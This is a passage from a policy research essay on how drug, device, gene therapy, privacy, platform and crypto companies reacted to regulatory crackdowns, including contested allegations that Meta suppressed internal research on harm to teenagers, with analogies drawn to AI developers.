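The FDA monitors drugs after approving them and sometimes issues a public advisory about a newly discovered danger. *Find and Replace* (Krieger, Li and Thakor, 2021) followed 607 publicly traded drug companies from 2000 to 2016, of which 54 received a total of 175 advisories. Companies can't easily predict these advisories. In 2017, the FDA's drug safety office supported 7,446 safety reviews, and only 11 cases led to an advisory.

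In the year of an advisory and the three years after it, a company's earnings fell by 17.8 percent of its assets, compared with companies with no recent advisory. Its research spending rose by 21.4 percent of its assets, a large increase even in an industry where such spending averages 59 percent of assets.

The extra money went mainly into buying drugs that other companies were developing. The yearly chance of such a purchase rose by about 8 percentage points, compared with an average of 6 percent across the whole sample. Companies tended to buy drugs that were already in later trials and treated the same kinds of disease as the old drug. They didn't start significantly more projects of their own. Krieger and colleagues argue that a warned company still has the sales teams and medical contacts it built up for the old drug, and needs a replacement to make use of them.

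Competitors that were developing drugs in the same area but had none on the market there did the opposite, starting fewer projects and shutting down more. They may have expected doctors and patients to distrust the whole area for a while, and they had no sales teams there to keep busy.

Galasso and Luo describe research by Ball and colleagues in which medical device recalls had the reverse effect, with innovation falling at the company responsible and rising among its rivals. A recall may disrupt the company more than an advisory does, or replacement devices may be harder to buy than replacement drugs. Nobody can tell from the penalty alone which companies will do more research afterward.

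If a government banned Alder's medical chatbot, Alder might similarly buy a start-up with a nearly finished replacement. Its research budget would rise sharply, but its own testing methods might not change at all. Drug advisories are also limited as evidence about regulatory memory. Krieger and colleagues chose them partly because each one concerns a particular drug and reveals nothing new about the FDA's standards, so they show how companies react to losing sales more than how they react to a regulator they have learned to fear.

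The case of Vioxx, a bestselling painkiller, changed what people expected of regulators. Its maker, Merck, suddenly withdrew it on September 30, 2004, because of concerns about heart disease. The withdrawal reshaped drug regulation and raised new doubts about a whole class of painkillers, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain*. In April 2005, the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw a similar drug, Bextra, which had earned more than $1 billion in 2004.

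Regulators also remember past scandals. Pink Sheet's *COX-2 Market Growth Could Be Stalled Until Release Of Long-Term Safety Data* reports that the FDA's outside advisers were still wary of making a similar mistake four years after Vioxx was withdrawn. At a meeting about Actemra, an unrelated drug from Roche, they worried that raised cholesterol in patients could be an early sign of heart trouble. A company that had no part in a scandal may therefore face harder questions years later, and it may do extra safety studies because it expects them.

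A rejected application can make a company more cautious than a warning does. According to a commentary in Pharmaceutical Executive (2026), drug companies that receive an unexpected rejection become less likely to invest in unrelated products and disproportionately end their riskier and more novel projects. The commentary's explanation is that managers lose faith in the internal measures that led them to apply. "Riskier" here means more likely to fail commercially, but a novel drug can be safer for patients than the one it would replace.

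### The cost of going first

Even without a crackdown, the first company to offer a new kind of product may face more regulatory uncertainty than those that follow. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first entrants in a new category of medical device spent 34 percent (7.2 months) longer in the approval process than later entrants. By a rough calculation, a delay of that length adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

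Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. The delays were shorter when regulators had issued objective guidance, as Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen note. Pioneers seem to have waited longer because there was no agreed way to judge their devices, not because examiners needed extra time to understand the technology.

Small companies were least able to wait. The Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation* reports that firms short of money were 25 to 52 percent less common among pioneers than among followers. Stern's results concern delay and which firms enter the market. A longer review may still have been justified if it caught dangerous faults.

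*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) looked directly at safety as well as innovation after the FDA relaxed its requirements for some established types of medical device but not others. Companies, especially smaller ones with little experience of regulation, developed more and better technologies in the deregulated types. A Cato Institute brief of the same title, based on an earlier version of the research, concludes that deregulation can also make products safer. These devices had a long record of use, so the result may not hold for products whose dangers nobody yet understands.

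If governments start to review frontier AI models before release, the first model with a new ability may be delayed while officials work out how to test it. Every developer would then have a reason to let a rival go first. That might slow the race between developers, but it would also penalize a developer that submitted a new safety method for approval.

### Gene therapy after the death of Jesse Gelsinger

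On September 17, 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, four days after doctors injected him with a corrective gene inside a disabled cold virus (an adenovirus). Researchers hadn't told him about side effects in earlier patients or about two laboratory monkeys that had died after high doses of adenoviruses, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine.

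On January 21, 2000, the FDA suspended all eight gene therapy trials at the university's institute (Halim, *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*). The agency later barred the institute and its director, James Wilson, from human trials for at least five years, citing repeated and deliberate violations of the trial rules (Scientific American). The punished researchers could hardly respond by running safer trials, so the case mainly shows how everyone else responded to the penalties.

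Other researchers soon reported 691 serious adverse events in gene therapy to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research. The NIH had never seen 652 of them, although federal rules required researchers to report them, according to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*. The NIH was cracking down on late reporting, so researchers now risked more by staying silent than by disclosing an old problem.

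Many of the reports didn't explain why patients had died. A spokesman for the drug maker Schering-Plough confirmed that three liver cancer patients had suffered serious side effects after similar treatment but wouldn't disclose the details, according to a news story that IATP reposted. In *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects*, a working group advising the NIH unanimously recommended that the agency change how it reviews trial plans, but the group couldn't agree unanimously on how to handle reports of serious adverse events.

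Hollon's *Seeking Safer Treatment* reported in the year after the death that many researchers had also turned to "gutless" adenoviruses, which contain none of the virus's own genes, in the hope that they would be less dangerous. The extent of the switch is unclear. A later count of 1,338 trials in *Arthritis gene therapy's first death* found that adenovirus was the most common viral carrier, at 24.7 percent, but it doesn't separate gutless viruses from older ones, or trials before 1999 from those after it.

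Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* repeats a common account in which funding dried up and the field stalled. Trial counts partly support this. *Gene therapies development* reports that the number of trials peaked at 117 in 1999 and again at 120 in 2008, before rising to 163 in 2015. Growth stopped for years, but researchers kept starting new trials. Early gene therapy had also produced few cures, so investors had reasons to leave besides fear of regulators.

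A second shock came in January 2003, when the FDA halted trials that used retroviruses, another type of virus, in blood stem cells after a second child in a French trial developed an illness like leukemia. Its advisers met in February to discuss safeguards, and it eased the ban in April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*. Safer viruses became available from 2007, *20 Years of Legislation* notes, and successful treatments followed. The overall record is consistent with safety work rising while growth in the field stalled, but without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of either the crackdowns caused.

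The large number of late reports is probably the most useful part of this case for AI. It suggests that a crackdown can reveal hidden problems if regulators punish failure to report and researchers believe that reporting old problems is safer than staying silent. It also suggests that a regulator relying on mandatory reports knew about very few of the problems before the crackdown.

### Which outcomes measure safety

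Megawatts, capital spending, research budgets, total patents and numbers of trials measure activity. They can rise while products become more dangerous, and fall because companies have dropped their worst ideas. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen point out that research spending may also include the cost of complying with rules. Companies in some industries also patent a far larger share of their inventions than companies in other industries.

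Patents for controlling radiation and applications that mention dose are better evidence, because they show work on a particular hazard. But they still measure effort rather than harm, since a safer scanner protects nobody until a hospital installs it and its staff use it properly. The fall in high-radiation scans is more direct evidence of what happened to patients, because it must have reduced their exposure, though some may have missed a diagnosis they needed. The best measure would be the number of people injured per use of a product, before and after a crackdown.

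Counting injuries requires reliable reports, and crackdowns also affect reporting. The NIH learned of hundreds of gene therapy injuries in a few months because researchers had begun to report them, and most of the injuries were old. Suppose an AI developer reports 50 dangerous failures in the year after a crackdown, up from 5 the year before. Its models may have become more dangerous, or its staff may have started recording failures they used to ignore. An auditor could check whether the models had become more dangerous by running the same tests on the old and new models, if the developer had kept the old ones.

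## Investment after crackdowns on technology platforms and financial technology

Some software companies that have been through regulatory crackdowns, including Google, Meta and Alibaba, now build advanced AI models. Europe's privacy law, China's campaign against its internet platforms and the US lawsuits against cryptocurrency firms all changed what technology companies expected of governments. Economists have mostly measured changes in investment and share prices, though some who studied privacy also measured whether companies took more care.

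### Fewer start-ups under Europe's privacy law

The European Union passed its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it took effect on May 25, 2018. Organizations that handle data about people in the EU need a legal basis for doing so, such as consent, and must report data breaches within 72 hours. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Regulators later used the GDPR to impose sudden, large penalties, but the law itself wasn't a crackdown, because companies had two years' notice.

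Investors reacted to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mostly when it took effect rather than when it passed. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* found that, after it took effect, European technology start-ups raised less money, in fewer deals, than start-ups elsewhere. Losses were largest among companies that were new, relied on data or sold to consumers. *Economic research on privacy regulation*, a 2023 review by the economist Garrett Johnson, reports that the number of EU deals fell by 26 percent.

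Distant investors were especially wary. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 percent in Europe's data-heavy industries, relative to other industries and to the United States. American investors may find it harder than European ones to predict what European regulators will do.

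These estimates could be too high. If an investor moved money from a Berlin start-up to one in Boston, the comparison would count the move twice, as a loss for Europe and a gain for the American companies that serve as the benchmark. The estimates could also be too low, because the law applied to many companies outside Europe.

The largest reported effect is on phone apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the arrival of new ones. A summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, reports that the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40 percent, which suggests that the missing apps were not all ones that nobody would have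 used. It also reports that European apps became less intrusive.

*GDPR* (2025), a discussion paper from CNIL, the French data protection authority, objects that the app study really measured Google's own actions. CNIL enforces the law and has an interest in defending it, but the objection is reasonable because the study compared apps before and after the law, and Google controls what its store offers. If Google removed apps to avoid fines, the law was still the cause, but the app makers would have learned to fear Google more than the regulator.

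Estimates of lost profits also vary. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies in 61 countries by how much business their industries did with the EU. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen report that, in that study, profits at heavily exposed companies fell by an average of 8 percent and sales by 2 percent. A 2024 study by Frey and Presidente, which CNIL cites, found that European technology firms lost 2.1 percent of their profits and none of their sales. The samples differ, but a company that read only the first study would expect privacy rules to cost it far more than one that read only the second.

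### Security staff and stored data

The best evidence on safety work comes from Britain. Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum (2023), in *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, used records of more than 5,000 actions by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, to identify the industries it pursued most. They then compared job advertisements in those industries with advertisements in other industries in the same local area.

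Researchers studied hiring after two changes in UK data protection law. In 2015, the government stopped requiring the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) to prove substantial damage or distress before imposing certain fines, so fines became more frequent. In 2018, a new act applied the GDPR and raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue. In the industries the ICO pursued most, the share of job advertisements asking for cybersecurity skills rose by 26 percent after the first change and by up to 52 percent after the second.

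The smaller figure is more useful for judging enforcement because the 2015 change made punishment more likely without giving companies new duties. The 2018 act also added new duties, so bigger fines can't account for all of the later increase.

Companies that held a lot of data responded, and the response was stronger among those with plenty of cash. Less data-intensive companies didn't change their hiring significantly. This is roughly what a regulator would want, although a company can hold sensitive data without having the money to protect it.

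While security work rose in the same industries, the rate at which new firms appeared fell by up to 12 percent and the rate at which firms closed rose by up to 13 percent.

Advertising for security staff doesn't prove that breaches fell. *Study finds GDPR reduced value but increased cybersecurity*, an article in Accounting Today, describes a study which found that companies covered by the GDPR lost market value in the week it became enforceable but suffered fewer data breaches in the long run. Garrett Johnson warns that breach counts are hard to interpret because the law also makes companies notice and report more breaches. That should raise the count, so a drop is stronger evidence that breaches became rarer, unless companies were hiding them.

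Companies also kept less data, which left less for criminals to steal. Compared with American firms, EU firms stored 26 percent less data on Microsoft's cloud service in the law's second year and did 15 percent less computing there.

The number of companies selling privacy technology also grew, rising almost eightfold to 368 by 2023, although some of what they sell is software for managing compliance paperwork. CNIL cites research that found more patents for technology related to the GDPR and no significant net effect on AI patents. But in a 2018 survey that Garrett Johnson describes, 35 percent of German companies said data protection rules hampered their innovation, and 4.7 percent said the rules helped.

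Some early caution disappeared within months. In May 2018, websites cut the number of outside companies they let track visitors, then went back to the old level. Regulators didn't fine that industry until the end of 2020. The lack of enforcement may explain the reversal, but so may the growth of online advertising. The reduction in stored data, by contrast, grew over time. Companies that reorganized their databases out of fear may keep the changes after the fear fades.

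### What other websites learned from two fines

In December 2021, CNIL fined Google and Meta because their cookie banners, which ask visitors to allow tracking, made refusing harder than accepting. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) reconstructed old versions of European websites from internet archives to see how other sites reacted. Toubiana works at CNIL.

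The number of French sites with a reject button rose by about 16 percent by March 2022 and by a further 22 percent by September. Some owners may have acted on the decision, while others may have waited until April, when Google announced that it would redesign its banner. CNIL had recommended how to design banners in January 2020 and had given sites until March 2021 to follow the advice, but neither date was followed by a similar increase. The French figures cover only 81 websites, so the whole pattern reflects a few dozen decisions.

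A comparison between countries points the other way. Reject buttons were more common in countries whose regulators had published guidance (a correlation of 0.62), and the correlation with the number of enforcement cases was weaker (0.42). The two results are compatible if fines are most effective when other companies can look up how to avoid them. CNIL had issued its advice almost two years before it penalized Google, so companies could check what to change.

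The correlations can't show what caused what. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) points out that the timing of enforcement may reflect how many people complain, how well-funded the regulator is, or how well companies already comply. A country where people care about privacy may have both an active regulator and companies that run their websites carefully.

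A direct threat can also work without a fine. In May 2021, the campaign group noyb filed complaints about 500 websites that used a popular brand of banner software, after contacting their owners. By August, 42 percent of the sites had fixed their problems. The website owners, not the makers of banner software, expected to pay any penalties. The makers responded little to enforcement, even though they could have fixed many sites at once by changing their standard designs.

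Because regulators can easily see a reject button, its presence is weak evidence of better privacy. A site can add the button and still track people who click it, and Dimova and colleagues note that some sites still ignore users' choices. An AI company could likewise respond to a rival's penalty by copying only the visible correction.

Websites outside Europe with few European visitors cut back their trackers more than websites that mainly served Europeans, according to research by Garrett Johnson and colleagues. This happened because fines depend on worldwide revenue. A site that earned 2 percent of its revenue in Europe risked as large a fine as a site with the same total revenue that earned 90 percent there, but it had far less revenue to lose by cutting trackers. An AI company could make the same calculation and keep a new product out of Europe.

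British enforcement later weakened. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*, counted just two fines and no enforcement notices under the UK's version of the GDPR in 2024/25. Fines then increased, and the law firm Slaughter and May counted six in 2025, totalling more than £20 million. The study of security hiring ends in 2020, so it can't show whether companies relaxed while enforcement was weaker.

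### China's campaign against its platforms

In November 2020, Chinese regulators canceled the $37 billion stock market listing of Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. Alibaba's co-founder, Jack Ma, had just publicly criticized banking regulators. In April 2021, regulators fined Alibaba a record $2.75 billion. They investigated the ride-hailing company Didi in July and froze new app releases by Tencent, a games and messaging company, in November, according to RANE's *In China, Regulations Empower the State to Steer Tech Innovation* (2022).

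*China's tech startups generated a record $131B in 2021* (eMarketer) reports that officials told 34 large internet companies to stop monopolistic practices or face a fate similar to Alibaba's.

The campaign reduced the value of Chinese shares by about $1 trillion in 2021. An index of Chinese internet companies fell from 14,735 points in February to around 6,700 later in the year, according to AVCJ's *China regulation shock and awe*. Part of that fall may be a sign that the policy was working, since a company that has to stop abusing a monopoly is worth less to its shareholders even if it is just as safe and useful to everyone else.

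Yet Chinese start-ups raised a record $131 billion in the same year. In a forum hosted by DigiChina, a lecturer at Leiden University argued that "tech crackdown" was the wrong name for the campaign, because it left robotics, semiconductors, biotech and business software almost untouched.

In *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, Rong, Sokol and colleagues compared 41 industries in which the big platforms were active with 127 in which they weren't, before and after China issued antitrust guidelines for platforms in February 2021. Monthly investments fell by 23 percent in the first group relative to the second, and the number of new firms fell by 17 percent. Early-stage funding fell the most. Founders who still started companies in those industries tended to avoid business models like those of the platforms, perhaps for fear of becoming targets themselves.

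Rong and colleagues attribute the decline to uncertainty about what regulators would allow as a start-up grew. The decline may also have occurred because the guidelines restrained the platforms' own investments and acquisitions, so start-ups lost a source of money and a likely buyer. Investors may also have moved money from the first group of industries to the second, in which case the gap between the two groups would overstate the loss of investment. Such a shift would be consistent with the record total for the year.

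The top ten platforms continued to fund research and development, spending more than 500 billion yuan from 2020 to 2022, according to China Briefing's *China Signals Support for Platform Companies Amid Easing 'Tech Crackdown'*. That total doesn't show what they would have spent without the crackdown. None of these figures shows whether Ant's loans became less risky or Didi protected its data better.

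The government began to support the platforms openly in 2023. In February 2025, President Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs at a summit that many saw as a symbolic end to the crackdown, as Gordon (2025) reported in *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma*. The Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* has since told the platforms to stop their price wars and invest in AI, according to The Next Web's *China just told its tech giants to stop fighting on price*. The platforms may therefore increase their AI spending because they have learned to follow instructions, rather than because they have forgotten the crackdown.

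### What Chinese AI founders seem to have learned

Founders who remember the crackdown on Ant Group might test their products more carefully, stay on good terms with officials, or leave China. There is little public evidence of more careful testing, but some evidence of the other two responses.

Manus, a start-up that makes AI assistants, moved its Chinese staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and cut dozens of jobs. Meta then bought it for $2 billion. On April 27, 2026, China's state planning agency ordered Meta to reverse the purchase on national security grounds, according to *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge* (Kam, 2026). Two of Manus's founders were reportedly barred from leaving China.

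In *What China's biggest entrepreneurs don't get*, Browne (2026) counts the Manus founders among the entrepreneurs, including Ma, who misread the government, and predicts that more founders will now leave. This is a columnist's opinion, and founders had other reasons to leave. Those interviewed for Bloomberg's *China AI Startups Head to Singapore in Bid for Global Growth* (2024) mentioned foreign capital, technology and customers, and one pair had struggled to find investors in Hangzhou. The 2021 crackdown may have contributed to that shortage of investors. If so, the pair were responding to its effect on investors and may not have feared regulators themselves.

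After seeing what happened to Manus, a founder could decide to leave China earlier, before building anything there that the government might want to keep, but could equally decide not to leave at all. Bloomberg reports that a dispute at another start-up, MiroMind, prompted comparisons with Manus. A leading scientist at MiroMind said that the company had tried to force him to relocate overseas, which the founder denied.

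Larger companies stay in close contact with the authorities. Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai attended talks about limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). A company in that position has a strong reason to learn what officials want. But so far, much of what officials have punished or discussed concerns who owns and uses Chinese AI, so a company that understands what they want might still not do any more safety testing.

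### Lawsuits in place of rules for cryptocurrency

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities, such as company shares. If a cryptocurrency token legally counts as a security, its seller has to register it and disclose information to buyers. For years the SEC and the industry disagreed about which tokens counted. According to Terms.law's *Understanding SEC Crypto Enforcement*, the agency brought more than 150 cryptocurrency enforcement actions from 2017 onward and moved from settlements meant to educate the industry to aggressive litigation.

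Critics called the SEC's approach "regulation by enforcement". The law firm Foley & Lardner notes that many observers thought it departed from the SEC's tradition of studying a market and consulting its participants before writing rules. Firms could guess from past lawsuits what the SEC considered illegal, but only after another firm had done it.

Saggu, Ante and Kopiec examined how the prices of particular tokens changed when the SEC named them as securities. To measure the effect of each announcement, they compared the token's actual return afterwards with its normal return. The named tokens lost value significantly. In a post for Oxford Law Blogs (2025), they write that every announcement was unexpected, so prices didn't already reflect it.

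A token's price can fall because traders expect exchanges to stop listing it, whether or not its issuer has protected customers' money. To learn whether firms improved their controls, researchers would need to count thefts, audits or compliance staff, much as Koutroumpis and colleagues counted job advertisements. The lawyer behind Terms.law says that founders who study past cases design more compliant products, but founders who consult a lawyer are probably more careful to begin with.

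In 2025, after a change of government, the SEC abandoned much of this approach. In February it dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase, the largest American exchange, which had fought the case. Companies that had settled earlier had already paid their penalties. In July, Congress passed a law for stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value. The consultancy Stout describes this as the start of a real regulatory framework.

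### What waiting out a regulator does to the next one

Coinbase may have fought simply because it thought it was right. Other companies could still conclude from the outcome that holding out is worthwhile.

Suppose obeying a disputed rule would cost a firm called Birch $50 million. If it doesn't obey, it will owe $100 million unless a new government drops the case first. Birch thinks there is a 20 percent chance of that, so its expected penalty is $80 million, and it obeys. Then it sees a new government drop a similar case against another firm, Alder. If Birch now puts the chance at 60 percent, its expected penalty falls to $40 million, and it waits.

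The regulator would have to raise the penalty above $125 million to get Birch to obey again. It could also bring cases that finish within one term of office, which would leave less time for a rescue. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, a conviction keeps firms careful because they learn from it that the regulator is active. Firms learn the opposite from a dropped case, and the effect may spread to other laws, since the investors Fabrizio studied came to distrust one energy law after their state had repealed another.

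If Birch had obeyed the first time, it would have spent $50 million while Alder spent nothing and perhaps took some of Birch's customers. A company with that experience may be slower to comply with the next rule, even a well-designed one.

A reversal needn't weaken deterrence of every offence. If a government drops its cases because the rule was unclear, but replaces the rule and keeps prosecuting fraud, companies have no reason to think fraud has become safe. Waiting for a reversal means paying lawyers and going without a verdict, which a large AI developer could do more easily than a start-up. The threat of enforcement would then be weakest for the companies with the most capable models.

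### Clarity, warning and permanence

| Episode | Clarity of the rules | Warning | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| European privacy law | Broad duties, with detailed guidance in some countries | Two years | Still in force, with uneven enforcement |
| China's platform campaign | Antitrust guidelines from February 2021, applied with wide discretion | Almost none for Ant, an explicit threat to 34 others | Eased from 2023 |
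| US cryptocurrency lawsuits | Long dispute over which tokens the law covered | Little before each case | Largely reversed in 2025 |

Almost all the evidence of safety work comes from the first row, European privacy, which is also the only one of these cases in which researchers looked for such work in any detail. Chinese platforms or American exchanges may have hired just as many security staff without anyone counting them. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that clear, lasting rules with plenty of notice make companies careful, or that sudden campaigns only frighten investors.

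Within Europe, where the comparison is fairer, French websites had clear official advice for almost two years but mostly changed their practices only after the penalties. Investors pulled back before any large fine. A vague threat may therefore be enough to discourage funding, while it takes an actual enforcement case to get a company to change its product.

### Less investment with more safety work

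Suppose 100 AI start-ups spend $10 million each, including $1 million on safety. After a crackdown, 25 of them close and the rest double their safety budgets while still spending $10 million each. Total investment falls from $1 billion to $750 million, but safety spending rises from $100 million to $150 million, and each remaining product gets twice as much testing. British industries followed roughly this pattern, with more security hiring and fewer new firms.

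The effect on the public also depends on which start-ups closed. If their products could not be made safe, the public benefits from the closures as well as from the extra testing. If they were developing better ways to test models, the surviving firms may have larger safety budgets but worse testing tools to spend them on.

Fewer start-ups also means less competition. The GDPR hurt small firms more than large ones in most of the studies Garrett Johnson reviewed, and the market for website technology became more concentrated. An AI race with fewer teams can be less dangerous, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. But customers who dislike a careless developer would have fewer alternatives, and a developer that doesn't expect to lose them has less reason to pay for safety that no regulator requires.

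## Chilling-effect studies: when firms stop looking for problems

When a company drops a lawful and useful safety study because it fears legal trouble, the loss is called a chilling effect. Such losses can be hard to measure because a study that was never run may leave no record, unlike the job advertisements and funding rounds that economists can count.

### How to count studies that never happened

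The simplest method is to compare the amount of research before and after a crackdown. Suppose a regulator punishes Alder, and Birch's studies of harm to users fall from 60 a year to 30. Birch may be afraid, or it may have cut its research budget. If its other studies fell from 200 to 150, a smaller budget would probably have cut the harm studies by a quarter too, to 45. Fear might then explain the loss of the other 15. But that estimate would be too high if Birch's staff had relabeled studies of compulsive use as studies of customer loyalty.

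Researchers can use surveys to ask people whether they held back and why, which they can't learn by counting studies. But surveys miss people who have left the field, and people with a grievance may be the most likely to answer. Some respondents may also blame the law when they dropped a study that was already going badly.

Internal documents record a firm's reasons at the time of the decision. They usually become public only through a leak or a lawsuit, so they cover few companies, and the lawyers who quote them choose the most damaging lines. The strongest chilling effects may also produce the fewest documents, because researchers stop proposing studies they expect company lawyers to refuse.

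### Meta before the leaks

In the fall of 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told Congress that the company's products worsened teenagers' mental health, a claim she had leaked internal research to support. The company, now called Meta, then began clamping down on its research teams, according to a March 2026 CNBC article that Currier quotes on a copyright blog.

But Meta had dropped at least one study of harm before the leaks. In 2020, its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on "Project Mercury", which measured the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. In a court filing described by Carrier Management (2025), US school districts say Meta then called off further work instead of publishing the findings.

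Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave a different reason for ending the study, according to Legal Reader. People who expect to feel better without Facebook may say that they do, whatever its actual effect. Stone said that the study began with a pilot to see whether the researchers could overcome this problem, and that it ended because they couldn't. The problem is real, since participants always know that they have quit. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a study ended for this reason or because the company disliked the answer.

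Memory of the 2021 leaks can't explain a decision made in 2020. Meta's behavior in 2020 also isn't a baseline free of regulatory memory, because the US Federal Trade Commission had fined the company $5 billion over privacy in 2019.

### What employees alleged in 2025

In September 2025, six current and former Meta employees accused the company of suppressing research on harm to children. One of them was Jason Sattizahn, a researcher there from 2018 to 2024. In Sattizahn (2025), *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, he told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had responded to Haugen's disclosures by tightening its control over research. He said researchers on sensitive subjects needed an assigned lawyer to approve their plans, data and reports at every stage. He also said Meta restricted which questions they could ask, softened or erased findings, and had outside contractors store reports of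 harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

Sattizahn's main examples come from virtual reality. In one of his surveys, 44 percent of headset users reported some harm in the previous three weeks, most often rudeness. He said Meta then removed questions about psychological and emotional harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. This would be the willful ignorance that Shavell's models predict when firms pay only for dangers they know about.

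In another example, Sattizahn said that Germany had banned sales of Meta's headsets for two years over the company's handling of user data, and allowed them again in 2022. He understood that his research there was supposed to show that the headsets were safe. When the research found that strangers were asking underage users for sex acts and nude photos, he said, Meta told him to erase the evidence. If this is true, the memory of a ban led the company to commission research and then to destroy the findings. But this is one person's account, and the ban concerned privacy rather than children's safety.

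The employees also gave documents to senators. A letter from ten senators, published in *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), describes a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide and bullying. When Meta's lawyers refused a study, they reportedly cited risks to the company's reputation and "regulatory concerns", including its wish to avoid "actual knowledge" that young children were using its products.

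That phrase has a legal meaning. The US children's privacy law covers services aimed at children, but covers other services only if the company actually knows it is collecting data from a child under 13. A study that counted such children could therefore create duties the company would not otherwise have. If the employees accurately reported the lawyers' reasons, the law gave Meta a reason not to look for these children.

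Meta denied the allegations, which its spokesperson called "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", as Serino reported for PBS. The company said that its lawyers couldn't approve or reject research projects and never edited results. In written answers to senators, Sattizahn (2025) replied that this didn't match his experience or that of other researchers he had worked with. Meta also said that its lawyers had long advised research teams and that this was uncontroversial. Savage (2025), another researcher who testified, replied that this would be true if the lawyers had only given advice.

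### What the courts saw

The strongest documentary evidence comes from *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a lawsuit in which the District accuses Meta of misleading consumers. Meta wanted to withhold four internal documents because they contained legal advice, which American courts normally keep confidential unless the client sought it to commit a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ruled that this exception applied.

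The four documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, shortly after federal courts began consolidating many lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. In two, researchers passed on advice from Meta's lawyers to remove parts of a study. Those parts showed that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, and government agencies investigating the company could have used them. In the third, researchers discussed how the lawyers, because of the lawsuits, had tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned legal advice about a presentation on harmful content that researchers had planned to give executives.

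These are researchers' messages about the advice rather than the lawyers' memos, but Meta didn't dispute their accuracy. They give fear of enforcement as the reason, in writing at the time, which the other evidence rarely does. The first two are about hiding a study's findings, and the third is about a decision on what to study.

Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed the advice to obscure its liability, but she expressly did not decide whether it had. Meta replied that the documents showed routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted research findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. Business groups supported Meta, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026) argued that the ruling threatened the confidentiality of ordinary advice on reducing the risk of lawsuits.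 Companies that lose that confidentiality might write down even less. An appeals court left the ruling in place in July 2026, as MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reports, but the court would have intervened only if the record had clearly ruled out fraud.

Federal judges have been more favorable to Meta. In January 2026, one ruled that the company hadn't tried to destroy evidence when it edited internal documents about young users (Yuan (2026), *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case*). In May, a magistrate judge refused to apply the fraud exception to messages in which Meta's lawyers urged changes to a slide deck, but he ordered the company to hand over the original version (Daily Journal (2026), *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*). The judges disagreed about whether such legal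 advice could amount to fraud, but both courts provide good evidence that lawyers asked staff to change internal material.

Further documents, made public in October 2026, show Meta rebuffing its own employees' efforts to study the effects of social media on teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026) describes one exchange in which a researcher asked whether the lawyers would approve a study that covered only positive outcomes. O'Connor, who researches how industries influence science and is a strong critic of Meta, argues that the lawyers feared what a fuller study would find.

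Yet research on harm didn't stop. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2026), cites a 2023 Instagram presentation in which 56 percent of surveyed teenagers said they found it hard to manage their time on social media. Those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. The presentation treated the problem partly as a reason the company was losing users, which may have made the research easier to justify.

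The documents therefore support only part of what the employees claimed. Meta's lawyers intervened in some research on teenagers, at least partly because of lawsuits and investigations. The claims that Meta ordered staff to destroy evidence, or used contractors to avoid knowing about harm, still rest mainly on the word of former employees.

### Verdicts based on a company's own research

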